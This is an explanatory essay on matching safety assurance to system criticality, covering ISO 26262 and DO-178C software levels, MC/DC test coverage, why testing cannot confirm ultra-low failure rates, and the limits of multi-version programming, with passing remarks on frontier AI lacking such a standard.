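# Matching Safety Assurance to Criticality: ISO 26262, DO-178C and the Missing Standard for Frontier AI

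## Safety assurance and system criticality

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. It includes testing, analysis, review and keeping records that let an outsider follow what the engineers did. How much assurance a system needs depends on its criticality, meaning how serious the harm from a failure could be. Engineers can look up the required amount in DO-178C for aircraft software and in ISO 26262 for the electrical and electronic systems of cars. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no such standard. Its developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) noted in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

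### Hazard, severity and risk

A car's steering and its infotainment screen both run on software, but their failures have very different consequences. In electric power steering, a motor adds to the driver's steering force. If a sensor misreads the direction of the driver's effort, the motor can push the wrong way and move the car sideways without any command from the driver. Becker, Brewer and colleagues traced this chain from the malfunction (the sensor fault) to the hazard (the unintended sideways motion) for the US Department of Transportation in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*.

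A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm when combined with certain circumstances around it. A car moving sideways, for example, can kill someone if there is oncoming traffic but harms nobody on an empty test track. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) includes the phrase "intermediate state where potential for harm exists", which places the hazard between the fault and the injury.

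Engineers assess safety for a whole system in a particular setting because safety depends so much on the surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It approves software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane.

Severity measures how bad the harm would be. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, defines four categories of severity. The worst, catastrophic, includes a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. The mildest, negligible, includes an injury that causes no lost workdays, or a loss under $100,000. Risk combines severity with likelihood. The department rates a catastrophic accident that is unlikely but possible during the life of a product as a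 serious risk, and a negligible accident that happens often as only a medium one.

The department calls a function safety-critical if its failure would lead directly to an accident in either of the two most severe categories, regardless of how likely the failure is. Steering is clearly safety-critical by this definition, unlike the music player.

The screen as a whole is harder to classify, because carmakers route so many other functions through it. In January 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, wrote to Tesla asking for a recall over failing display screens. When a screen failed, drivers lost the rear-view camera image and the controls for defogging and defrosting (NHTSA, 2021). According to FCA US's *Statement* of August 2026, the company is recalling an estimated 848,511 US vehicles because radio software may keep the rear-view camera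 image off the screen. For comparison, Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 over a defect in power-steering assistance that regulators said raised the risk of a crash, as Quartz (2026) reported. Both companies chose to fix the defects with a remote software update.

Criticality is therefore assigned to a function rather than to the hardware it runs on. Descriptions of ISO 26262 disagree about how to rate infotainment. The trade site EE World puts the radio and video player at level A, the least demanding of the four automotive levels, and steering at level D, the most demanding. Jama Software, in *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, puts infotainment below level A, in a category where ordinary quality management is enough, because its failure does not directly cause injury. That seems the better reading for a music player. Jama also warns that windscreen defrosting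 may run on the same hardware as cabin heating, but losing sight of the road is a separate hazard that needs its own rating.

### Making a system safe and showing that it is safe

Engineers make a system safer by removing hazards or by reducing the harm those hazards can do. Bloomfield and Rushby give fire as an example. Designers can remove the flammable material and the sources of ignition. If they add an extinguishing system instead, they must also consider what happens when it fails.

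A system can be safe without giving anyone else a reason to believe that it is. Two identical steering controllers with no faults are equally safe on the road, but if only one comes with test records and analyses, a regulator has grounds to approve only that one. A controller with extensive records can also have a flaw that nobody found.

Some design measures do much more for safety than for assurance. For example, engineers sometimes install a second, independently developed component and compare its outputs with those of the first. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that this generally makes systems more reliable, but they point out that engineers struggle to show how much it helps in any particular case, because they cannot assume that the two components will fail independently. A thoroughly checked monitor that watches the main software while it runs can improve both safety and confidence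 in the system.

A safety case is the usual way to show that a system is safe. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the steering, the top claim might be that uncommanded sideways motion does not pose an unacceptable danger on public roads. Narrower claims about the sensor, the control unit and the motor would support it, and test results and analyses would support those. Because the argument covers only the stated use, the same steering in a racing car would need a new one.

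The UK Ministry of Defence requires its contractors to provide safety cases supported by different kinds of evidence, so that an error in one piece does not invalidate the whole argument. It also requires engineering work that can detect counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim, because a test that a steering system could not fail would not support the claim.

### How safe, and how sure

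According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a complete safety case should establish how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. Each judgment needs its own requirement.

How safe a system must be depends on tolerable risk, the level of risk that society or a regulator accepts in return for the system's benefits. Engineers cannot calculate this level from the design. Bloomfield and Rushby call tolerable risk a social and political issue, and observe that people seem to tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains.

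British practice sorts risks into three bands. Following established good practice is generally enough for broadly acceptable risks. The people responsible must reduce intolerable risks whatever the cost. They must keep reducing risks in the middle band until the cost of reducing them further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. In British defence projects, the contractor supplies the argument and evidence, but only a designated accountable person may judge that the remaining risk is tolerable.

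Confidence is the degree of belief that a safety claim is true. For a catastrophic failure in an aircraft, the claim might be a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour, which means less than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, of continuous flight. That probability is the level of safety, and engineers who are 95% confident that the aircraft meets it expect to be wrong about one such claim in twenty. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been wrong in one of every twenty past predictions of sun, so that the 95% describes the quality of the forecasting rather than tomorrow's weather.

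A small calculation shows why confidence matters so much when the harm is severe. Suppose engineers claim that dangerous steering faults occur at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and they are 99% confident. Suppose also that if they are wrong, the true rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one fault in 100,000 hours. The expected rate, averaged over both possibilities, is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁷ per hour.

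The expected failure rate is about a hundred times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is false. Claiming a rate ten times lower with the same 1% doubt would barely change the expected rate, whereas cutting the doubt from 1% to 0.1% would reduce it about ninefold. The same 1% doubt would matter little for a music player, because its failure hurts nobody.

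Bloomfield and Rushby expect the confidence a system needs to be orders of magnitude higher for products that could do significant harm than for everyday ones. They apply the same reasoning to deployment, arguing that anyone deciding whether to put a system into service should ask how much harm could occur before a mistake was noticed, and whether it would still be possible to recover.

### Why engineers ration assurance

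Assurance takes time, money and skilled people. For aircraft software it consists mainly of code review, testing and static analysis (examining a program without running it). Bloomfield and Rushby describe these methods as fairly elementary, but also slow and expensive. Failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour are outside any individual's experience, and reaching them takes very disciplined engineering and what Bloomfield and Rushby call "massive investment in assurance".

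Critical systems need different methods of development and justification, not only more effort with the ordinary ones. A company cannot build its steering software the way it builds a music player and then just test it for longer.

A carmaker that applied the most rigorous safety assurance to every function would spend months of expert review on the music player, leaving those experts less time for the steering, while one that applied the minimum everywhere would check the steering no more thoroughly than the music player. Bloomfield and Rushby accept much lighter assurance methods for products such as home fridges. Barrett and colleagues also think lower confidence can be acceptable when the risk of harm is lower, and suggest that a numerical measure of confidence could help engineers decide when to stop assurance work.

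### How a graded standard works

A graded standard turns this rationing into a procedure. Engineers classify the harm that a failure could cause and assign the corresponding level. They then do the work that the level requires, and someone else checks it. Higher levels require more rigour, meaning more demanding methods, more thorough work and a more independent checker. The US Department of Defense defines rigour for software as the depth and breadth of analysis and verification needed for sufficient confidence that a function will perform as required.

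Under the department's scheme for software, engineers first place the worst accident in one of the four severity categories, then ask how much control the software has over anything dangerous. The range runs from software that acts on its own, with no possibility of safe intervention in time, to software that neither controls anything related to safety nor supplies safety-related information. The scheme uses control instead of likelihood because, in the department's view, engineers cannot estimate the failure rate of software from past data as they can for hardware.

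A matrix combines severity and control into an index from 1 to 5, where 1 is the most demanding. The scheme is for military equipment, and carmakers have their own, but three functions of a car can illustrate it. The example assumes steer-by-wire with no backup, so the driver's commands reach the road wheels only electronically.

| Function | Worst accident | Software's control | Index | Minimum safety work |
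|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer-by-wire | Catastrophic | Acts with no time for safe intervention | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| Rear-view camera image | Catastrophic | Informs a driver who also has mirrors | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| Music player | None | None | 5 | None, once safety engineers confirm the rating |

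The middle row is debatable. An analyst who thought that drivers rely on the camera to avoid hitting a child might put the software in a higher control category, which could raise the index to 2 or 1. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 also adds analysis of the code. Much of the dispute in a graded scheme is likely to be about the classification, since it almost automatically determines the required work.

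The civil standards share this pattern but differ in what they classify. DO-178C grades aircraft software from A, the most demanding, to E, by the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. ISO 26262 considers severity, how often the dangerous driving situation arises, and how well people could control the outcome.

Safety checking relies on independence, meaning that whoever checks a piece of work should not have produced it. More critical systems usually require more independence. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes a contractor's own safety auditor, who must be separate from the teams being audited, from an independent safety auditor, who comes from an outside organisation and works on the ministry's behalf. An outsider has less reason to share the developer's hopes for the product. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for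 what one already believes) as the main dangers in assurance itself.

Under the American scheme, if a team leaves required work undone, the gap is recorded as a risk whose level matches the index: high for index 1, serious for index 2, and so on down to low for index 4. The programme manager is told the risk level, must either fund the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk, and must document the decision. For high and serious risks, a representative of the equipment's users must also agree before the responsible authority can accept the risk.

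## From 1982: aircraft software levels and DO-178C

Under the US airworthiness regulations for large aeroplanes, the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely that failure must be. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to meet this rule in advisory circular 25.1309, which first appeared as *System Design Analysis* (1982). In the same year RTCA, an American organisation that develops aviation standards, published the first edition of DO-178. Engineers use the circular to work out how bad a failure would be, and DO-178 to find out how thoroughly they must check software that could cause it.

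### How rare a failure must be

The current circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines five classes of failure. The limits below are average probabilities per flight hour. Engineers normally calculate the average by dividing the probability of the failure on a typical flight by the length of that flight in hours.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Required likelihood | Limit per flight hour |
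|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | Any | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, or distress and possibly injuries in the cabin | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ |
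| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ |

A failure that killed one passenger could therefore count as hazardous, whereas the US Department of Defense puts any death in its worst category.

If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in total. Over that time, a hazardous failure that just met its limit would happen about six times, and a catastrophic failure at its own limit would have roughly a 6% chance of ever happening. That 6% chance fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", a failure that nobody expects during the operational life of all aircraft of the type.

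The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. By the FAA's account, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from aircraft systems. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which proved impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and shared the allowance equally among them:

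10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figure of 100 was a convenient assumption. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would reach three times the original allowance. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under this guidance have been acceptably safe in service, and it warns that the limits are not goals for accident rates.

Meeting the numerical limit is also not enough, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. Critical systems therefore usually need backups, but a backup can fail unnoticed, which makes losing both units much more likely. Suppose a main unit and a backup each fail independently once in 100,000 hours. If the crew tests both before every one-hour flight, the chance of losing both on one flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, well inside the limit. If a dead backup can go unnoticed for up to 1,000 hours,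 it will be out of action about 0.5% of the time, and the chance of losing both rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the limit. The FAA expects designers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical. For those that remain, one acceptable approach is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time a failure can stay hidden below 1/1000. In this example the product is 1/100.

### From a hazard to a software level

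A backup computer protects against broken parts, but not against programming errors if it runs the same program. The FAA classifies mistakes in requirements, design or implementation as development errors, separate from failures. Engineers can find these errors in a simple device by testing it exhaustively. In a complex system, they may be unable to determine all its possible states, or there may be too many tests to run. They instead use development assurance, a planned set of activities that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors. This work must be more rigorous when the possible failure is more severe.

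Two documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body, describe what happens before programmers write any code. ARP4754 covers developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761 covers methods for assessing their safety. Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list what the aircraft and its systems must do, consider how each function could fail, and put each failure into one of the five classes. A predictive windshear system, which warns pilots of dangerous changes in the wind ahead, may contain complex software, but its possible failures are easy to describe. The FAA summarises them as false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict windshear.

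The worst failure to which the software could contribute then sets its level:

- catastrophic: level A
- hazardous: level B
- major: level C
- minor: level D
- no safety effect: level E

Cargo-compartment fire protection shows how a failure's class translates into a software level. The FAA accepts that a single failure may disable this protection, since a fire would also have to break out to cause harm. But such a failure should meet the criteria for the major class, which corresponds to level C. Redundancy and other protective features of a design can justify a lower level than the function alone would.

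DO-178C assigns no failure rates to its levels, because engineers cannot confirm rates this low by testing software. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a study for the US road-safety regulator, observes that DO-178C measures software risk by severity alone. It suggests that carmakers could do the same where they have no statistically valid probability of failure.

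The classification also depends on what engineers assume about pilots. They may rely on the crew to handle a failure that the crew would recognise and could respond to without exceptional skill or strength. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors, so these assumptions rest on the judgment of pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists, sometimes supplemented by simulator tests. The 2024 circular puts more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots respond to failures, as Congress required in a 2020 law that followed two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

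### From DO-178 to DO-178C

The first DO-178 had three levels: critical, essential and non-essential. The FAA used the same categories for aircraft functions in its 1982 circular. DO-178A, published in 1985, numbered the levels 1 to 3. Work on a complete rewrite began in 1989 and produced DO-178B in December 1992. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) credits that edition with expanding the number of levels and introducing the tables that list the objectives for each one. The FAA's own rule did not gain a separate hazardous class until August 2024.

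After twelve years of use, DO-178B had prompted many questions from developers about its wording, and it did not deal adequately with newer ways of developing software. In December 2004, RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee, which finished DO-178C in November 2011. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) reports no perceived need to make compliance harder, because DO-178B already struck the right balance between effort and confidence. The revision therefore aimed to improve the standard "without raising the bar".

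The committee kept most of the old text but corrected errors, filled gaps and resolved some ambiguities. To keep the main document independent of any particular technology, it put guidance on specific techniques into three supplements, which cover model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (the use of mathematics to prove properties of a program). A separate document covers software tools.

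DO-178C raised the number of objectives for level A from 66 to 71 and lowered the number for level D from 28 to 26. The amount of checking that an airliner's most critical software receives is therefore still largely a judgment made in 1992, in DO-178B. The changes were small enough that companies may still develop new software with the processes they set up for DO-178B. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) allows this if, among other conditions, the processes have no known deficiencies and have already produced software for a certified product at the same level or a higher one.

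### What each level adds

An objective in DO-178C is a result that developers must demonstrate, for example that the source code complies with the requirements it came from. Some objectives also require independence, which means that someone other than the person who produced the work must verify it.

| Level | Worst failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Code the tests must cover |
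|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Holloway and Graydon of NASA reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C for the FAA, level by level. At level D, developers turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements. They show that these are accurate and consistent, and trace each one to the system requirement it came from. They then test the finished program against the high-level requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs. They also need plans, version control and a way of reporting problems, but nobody has to review the source code line by line.

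Level C adds 36 objectives, by far the largest step, and most of them concern the inside of the program. Developers write low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from, and check them against the high-level ones. They review the software's architecture and source code, and test the program against the low-level requirements too. The traces now run from each system requirement through both layers of software requirements to the code, and from the requirements to the tests. A reviewer can follow them in either direction, to find a requirement that nobody implemented or a piece of code that serves no requirement. (Machine-learned components, whose behaviour comes from training data, offer little to trace in this way.)

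Programmers have to make some decisions that the system requirements don't settle, and DO-178C calls the resulting requirements "derived". Even at level D, the software team must give its derived high-level requirements to the people who assess the system's safety, because a choice that looks harmless to a programmer could create a hazard elsewhere in the aircraft.

Level B adds only seven objectives. Three concern compatibility with the computer that will run the software, three concern whether the team can verify its requirements, architecture and code, and one concerns test coverage. Level A adds two more, a stricter coverage criterion and a check on any machine code that the team cannot trace to the source code. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, sometimes insert such code.

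The number of objectives that require independence grows much faster than the total number of objectives. At levels C and D, only quality assurance, which checks that the team follows its own plans, must be independent. Level B requires independence for 13 more objectives, including the checks that the requirements are accurate and that the source code complies with them, and level A requires it for another 12. Above level C, the standard mostly changes who does the checking. The checker can still be a colleague from the same company, who is much less independent than the outside auditor that the UK Ministry of Defence uses.

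Holloway and Graydon found that in many places neither DO-178C nor its companion volume of explanations gives a reason why a set of objectives is sufficient for a given level. The table specifies how much checking engineers should do, but mostly without an argument that the amount is right.

They also found that the standard relies heavily on a separate safety process and on sound system requirements. DO-178C covers whether software meets its requirements, so a program that correctly implemented a dangerous requirement could meet every objective for level A. Only the earlier hazard analysis would prevent this.

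### Test coverage from level C to level A

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Under DO-178C, developers write tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure which parts of the code they reached. If some code remains untouched, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody intended. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), by engineers from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and Rockwell Collins, explains the method for DO-178B, whose coverage criteria DO-178C kept. It warns against writing tests from the code instead, because such tests cannot reveal a requirement that the programmers forgot to implement.

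An invented example shows how the three criteria differ. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that help to keep a landing aircraft on the runway. Suppose that the software should extend them when the left or the right main wheels are on the ground and the engines are at idle. Let A stand for "left wheels on the ground", B for "right wheels on the ground" and C for "engines at idle". The program extends the spoilers if

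(A or B) and C.

A, B and C are conditions, and the whole expression is a decision. Statement coverage, the criterion for level C, requires the tests to execute every statement in the program at least once. A single test with the left wheels down, the right wheels up and the engines at idle is enough here, because it makes the decision true and the program then executes the command to extend the spoilers.

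Decision coverage, which level B adds, requires every decision to come out both true and false. The tester could add a test with all wheels in the air and the engines above idle. Both tests would still miss two serious mistakes. The programmer could forget the right wheels and write "A and C", or could write "A or B or C", which extends the spoilers in mid-air whenever the engines are at idle.

For level A, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Every condition and every decision must be both true and false at least once, and the tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. The most direct way to show this is with two tests that differ only in that condition and give different outcomes.

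To find the pairs, the tester asks when each condition matters. The left wheels make a difference only if the right wheels are up and the engines are at idle. The right wheels make a difference only if the left wheels are up and the engines are at idle. The engines matter only if at least one set of wheels is down. Four tests supply all three pairs:

| Test | A: left wheels down | B: right wheels down | C: engines at idle | Spoilers extend |
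|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | True | Yes |
| 3 | False | False | True | No |
| 4 | True | False | False | No |

Tests 1 and 3 show the effect of A, tests 2 and 3 the effect of B, and tests 1 and 4 the effect of C. Four is the minimum, because a decision with n separate conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests. This set catches both earlier mistakes. The program that ignores the right wheels fails test 2, and the one that extends the spoilers in mid-air fails test 3.

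None of the four tests covers a normal landing, with both sets of wheels on the ground. An "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of A and B is true. If the programmer had used one here, the program would pass all four tests and achieve full MC/DC, but leave the spoilers retracted on every normal landing. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that the two kinds of "or" give different results only when both inputs are true. A tester who worked from the requirements would surely try a normal landing, which is why DO-178C treats coverage as a check on requirements-based tests, not as a substitute for them.

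MC/DC can also miss wrong numbers. If a signal should switch on above an altitude of 2,500 feet, tests at 25 and 32,000 feet satisfy the criterion, but a program with the threshold at 5,200 would pass them too. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501. They also show that the number of tests needed depends on how a programmer writes the logic. If the spoiler program first stored the result of "A or B" and then combined it with C on a separate line, three tests could satisfy the criterion for both lines, although the program would behave as before.

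Testing every combination of conditions would remove the problem with "exclusive or". The spoilers would need only eight tests, but the number doubles with each added condition. A decision with 36 conditions has about 69 billion combinations, which would take nearly 22 years to test at 100 per second. MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. It was a compromise from the start, as Chilenski and Miller (1994) sought many of the benefits of exhaustive testing in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, but with a number of tests that grows only in proportion to the number of conditions.

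Decisions that large are rare. In 1995, Chilenski counted the logical expressions in five pieces of level A equipment from two aircraft models, and Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce his figures. Of about 20,000 expressions, two had 36 or more conditions, and 81% had only one, for which MC/DC is no stricter than decision coverage.

### Open methods and staged approval

DO-178C sets objectives but lets developers choose how to meet them. It describes activities that would meet each objective, but a developer may use others if the certification authority agrees, so Holloway and Graydon treat the activities as suggestions. For example, a team can measure coverage by hand or with a tool. If a tool replaces work that a person would otherwise do or check, the team may have to qualify it, which means showing that it is trustworthy enough for the job.

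Even the standard as a whole is optional. The FAA describes it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the regulations, though a company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also allows alternatives. Its *AMC 20-115D* (2017) requires that they ensure an equivalent level of software safety and win the agency's approval. The company must show this equivalence itself, and DO-178 has long been the main route to approval.

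Authorities typically review a project in four stages. They start with the plans, including the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, in which the developer explains how it intends to comply. During development, they review the requirements, design and code. They then review the tests and their results, and finally check whether the developer has met all its objectives. The early reviews let authorities object to a method or a proposed level before the developer has spent years working to it.

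Every level A project has the same number of objectives, but the amount of outside scrutiny can vary. The FAA may choose not to take part in this liaison, in which case the developer satisfies the relevant objectives by producing the required documents. The developer must still submit certain data and make the rest available on request.

The FAA approves software only as part of a larger product or within equipment that it authorises under one of its own technical standards. A company that wants to reuse approved software in another aircraft must therefore reassess the hazards in that aircraft. The FAA also requires the company to check the software's service history for safety problems and to compare the software's old level with the level the new installation needs. For instance, software that met level 2 of DO-178A is acceptable for levels B, C and D. For a level A function, the company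 must bring both the software and its development processes up to a newer edition of DO-178.

The cost of moving up a level is poorly documented. In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report an industry survey in which many developers considered MC/DC difficult and exorbitantly expensive. They attribute some of the difficulty to a lack of information about the criterion. The survey recorded developers' opinions about a single objective, so it cannot establish the cost of moving from level B to level A. The number of objectives is also of little help. Level A has only two more than level B, but one of them is MC/DC, and level A requires a second person for 12 more checks than level B does.

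## 1993: why process rigour stands in for measured failure rates

No practical amount of testing can confirm that software has a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion hours. Two papers reached this conclusion in 1993: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A regulator therefore cannot drop the objectives of DO-178C and instead ask the manufacturer to run the finished software until it demonstrates such a rate.

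### How long the test would take

Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the first day, and it will fail whenever the circumstances that trigger one recur exactly. Butler and Finelli still treat failures as random events, because the operating environment determines which inputs arrive and when one triggers a fault. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt).

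Suppose testers want to show that the rate is below some limit r. They need a test that software at the limit would probably fail. For 95% confidence, they run it for long enough that such software would get through without a failure only 5% of the time:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3/r.

The FAA's limits for aircraft systems then require these test times, if no failure occurs:

| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One copy | 1,000 copies at once |
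|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

For 99% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6. If the software fails once during the test and the testers do not repair it, they need about 4.7/r hours in total for 95% confidence. If they repair it, they must restart the test because the repaired software is a new program.

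Butler and Finelli chose a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that 10,000 copies of the system running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive, they noted, that testers rarely have more than ten copies. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

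Extrapolating from early bug repairs does not remove the need for impractically long testing. In this method, testers repair each bug they find, record how much longer the program then runs between failures, and fit a curve to the trend. Butler and Finelli applied it to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. By the fitted curve, reaching their target would require removing 23 bugs. The last bugs in each program would cause failures so rarely that finding the final one alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, even if the curve stayed accurate that far out.

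Systems that act rarely are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes only 1.3 years. A flight control system processes ten or more inputs every second, so testers cannot simulate the system's operating life much faster than real time.

The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, consider this assumption unwarranted for most software. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each would not have revealed the fault either, although the formula counts that as a million hours of evidence. Where such faults are possible, 3/r is an optimistic estimate of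 the testing required.

### What prior knowledge could add

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. They start with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates (the prior) and update it as the test proceeds. Littlewood and Strigini used this approach and found that it does not remove the difficulty.

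Take first an engineer with no initial preference for any rate. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the program survives another T hours is

t ÷ (t + T).

If an engineer starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. After t hours without a failure, the engineer can be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/t per hour.

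A more optimistic engineer can choose a prior equivalent to b hours of failure-free running before the test. After t hours of testing without a failure, the expected failure rate is then 1/(b + t) per hour. For that rate to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour after a test of 10,000 hours, a little over a year, b has to be 999,990,000 hours. The test supplies only 0.001% of the total hours, so the result comes almost entirely from the engineer's prior.

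Such a strong prior is hard to justify. Few comparable programs have a billion hours of recorded operation. A mathematical proof would help, but it shows only that the program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. Careful development is the most obvious reason for optimism, but the engineer needs to know how much a given amount of care lowers the failure rate, and measuring that would take the same impossible tests.

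### Why several versions do not solve the problem

Engineers might try to build a very reliable system from several moderately reliable programs. Separate teams write three versions from the same specification, and the system uses whichever output at least two of them agree on. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in a million executions. Testers can check that, since three million successful executions take only five weeks at one per second. The vote goes wrong only if two versions fail on the same input. If they fail independently, the probability of this is about

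3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution,

or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, and reported the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a version of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, without discussing it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

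Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different programmers into the same errors. They did not think that ambiguity in the specification was to blame.

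The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. They concluded that a multi-version system may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that multiple versions are useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs drew the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

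Voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, but the improvement was very uneven. About 68% of the groups never failed, while the worst failed on 419 inputs, far more than the independence calculation predicts. A designer who picked three programs could not tell in advance which kind of group they would form.

Independence would be harder to check in more reliable programs. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If these versions were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Experiments can therefore refute independence when programs fail often enough to observe,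 but they cannot establish it at the low failure rates that aircraft need.

Regulators disagree about how much to rely on separate versions of software. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA encourages dissimilar software and will not accept development assurance as the only protection against a common error that disables all flight controls. The FAA took a different view, and in 2022 the two agencies were trying to reconcile their positions. A second version may well be worth having, but nobody can defensibly quantify its benefit in advance.

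### Rigour without a failure rate

Butler and Finelli called this "a terrible bind" because regulators had to either relax the reliability target to something testable or give up on confirming it by experiment. The second option was already in use for software under DO-178B, completed the year before. The numerical limit still applied to the failure condition in the aircraft, and developers had to complete a prescribed set of objectives for any software that could contribute to that condition.

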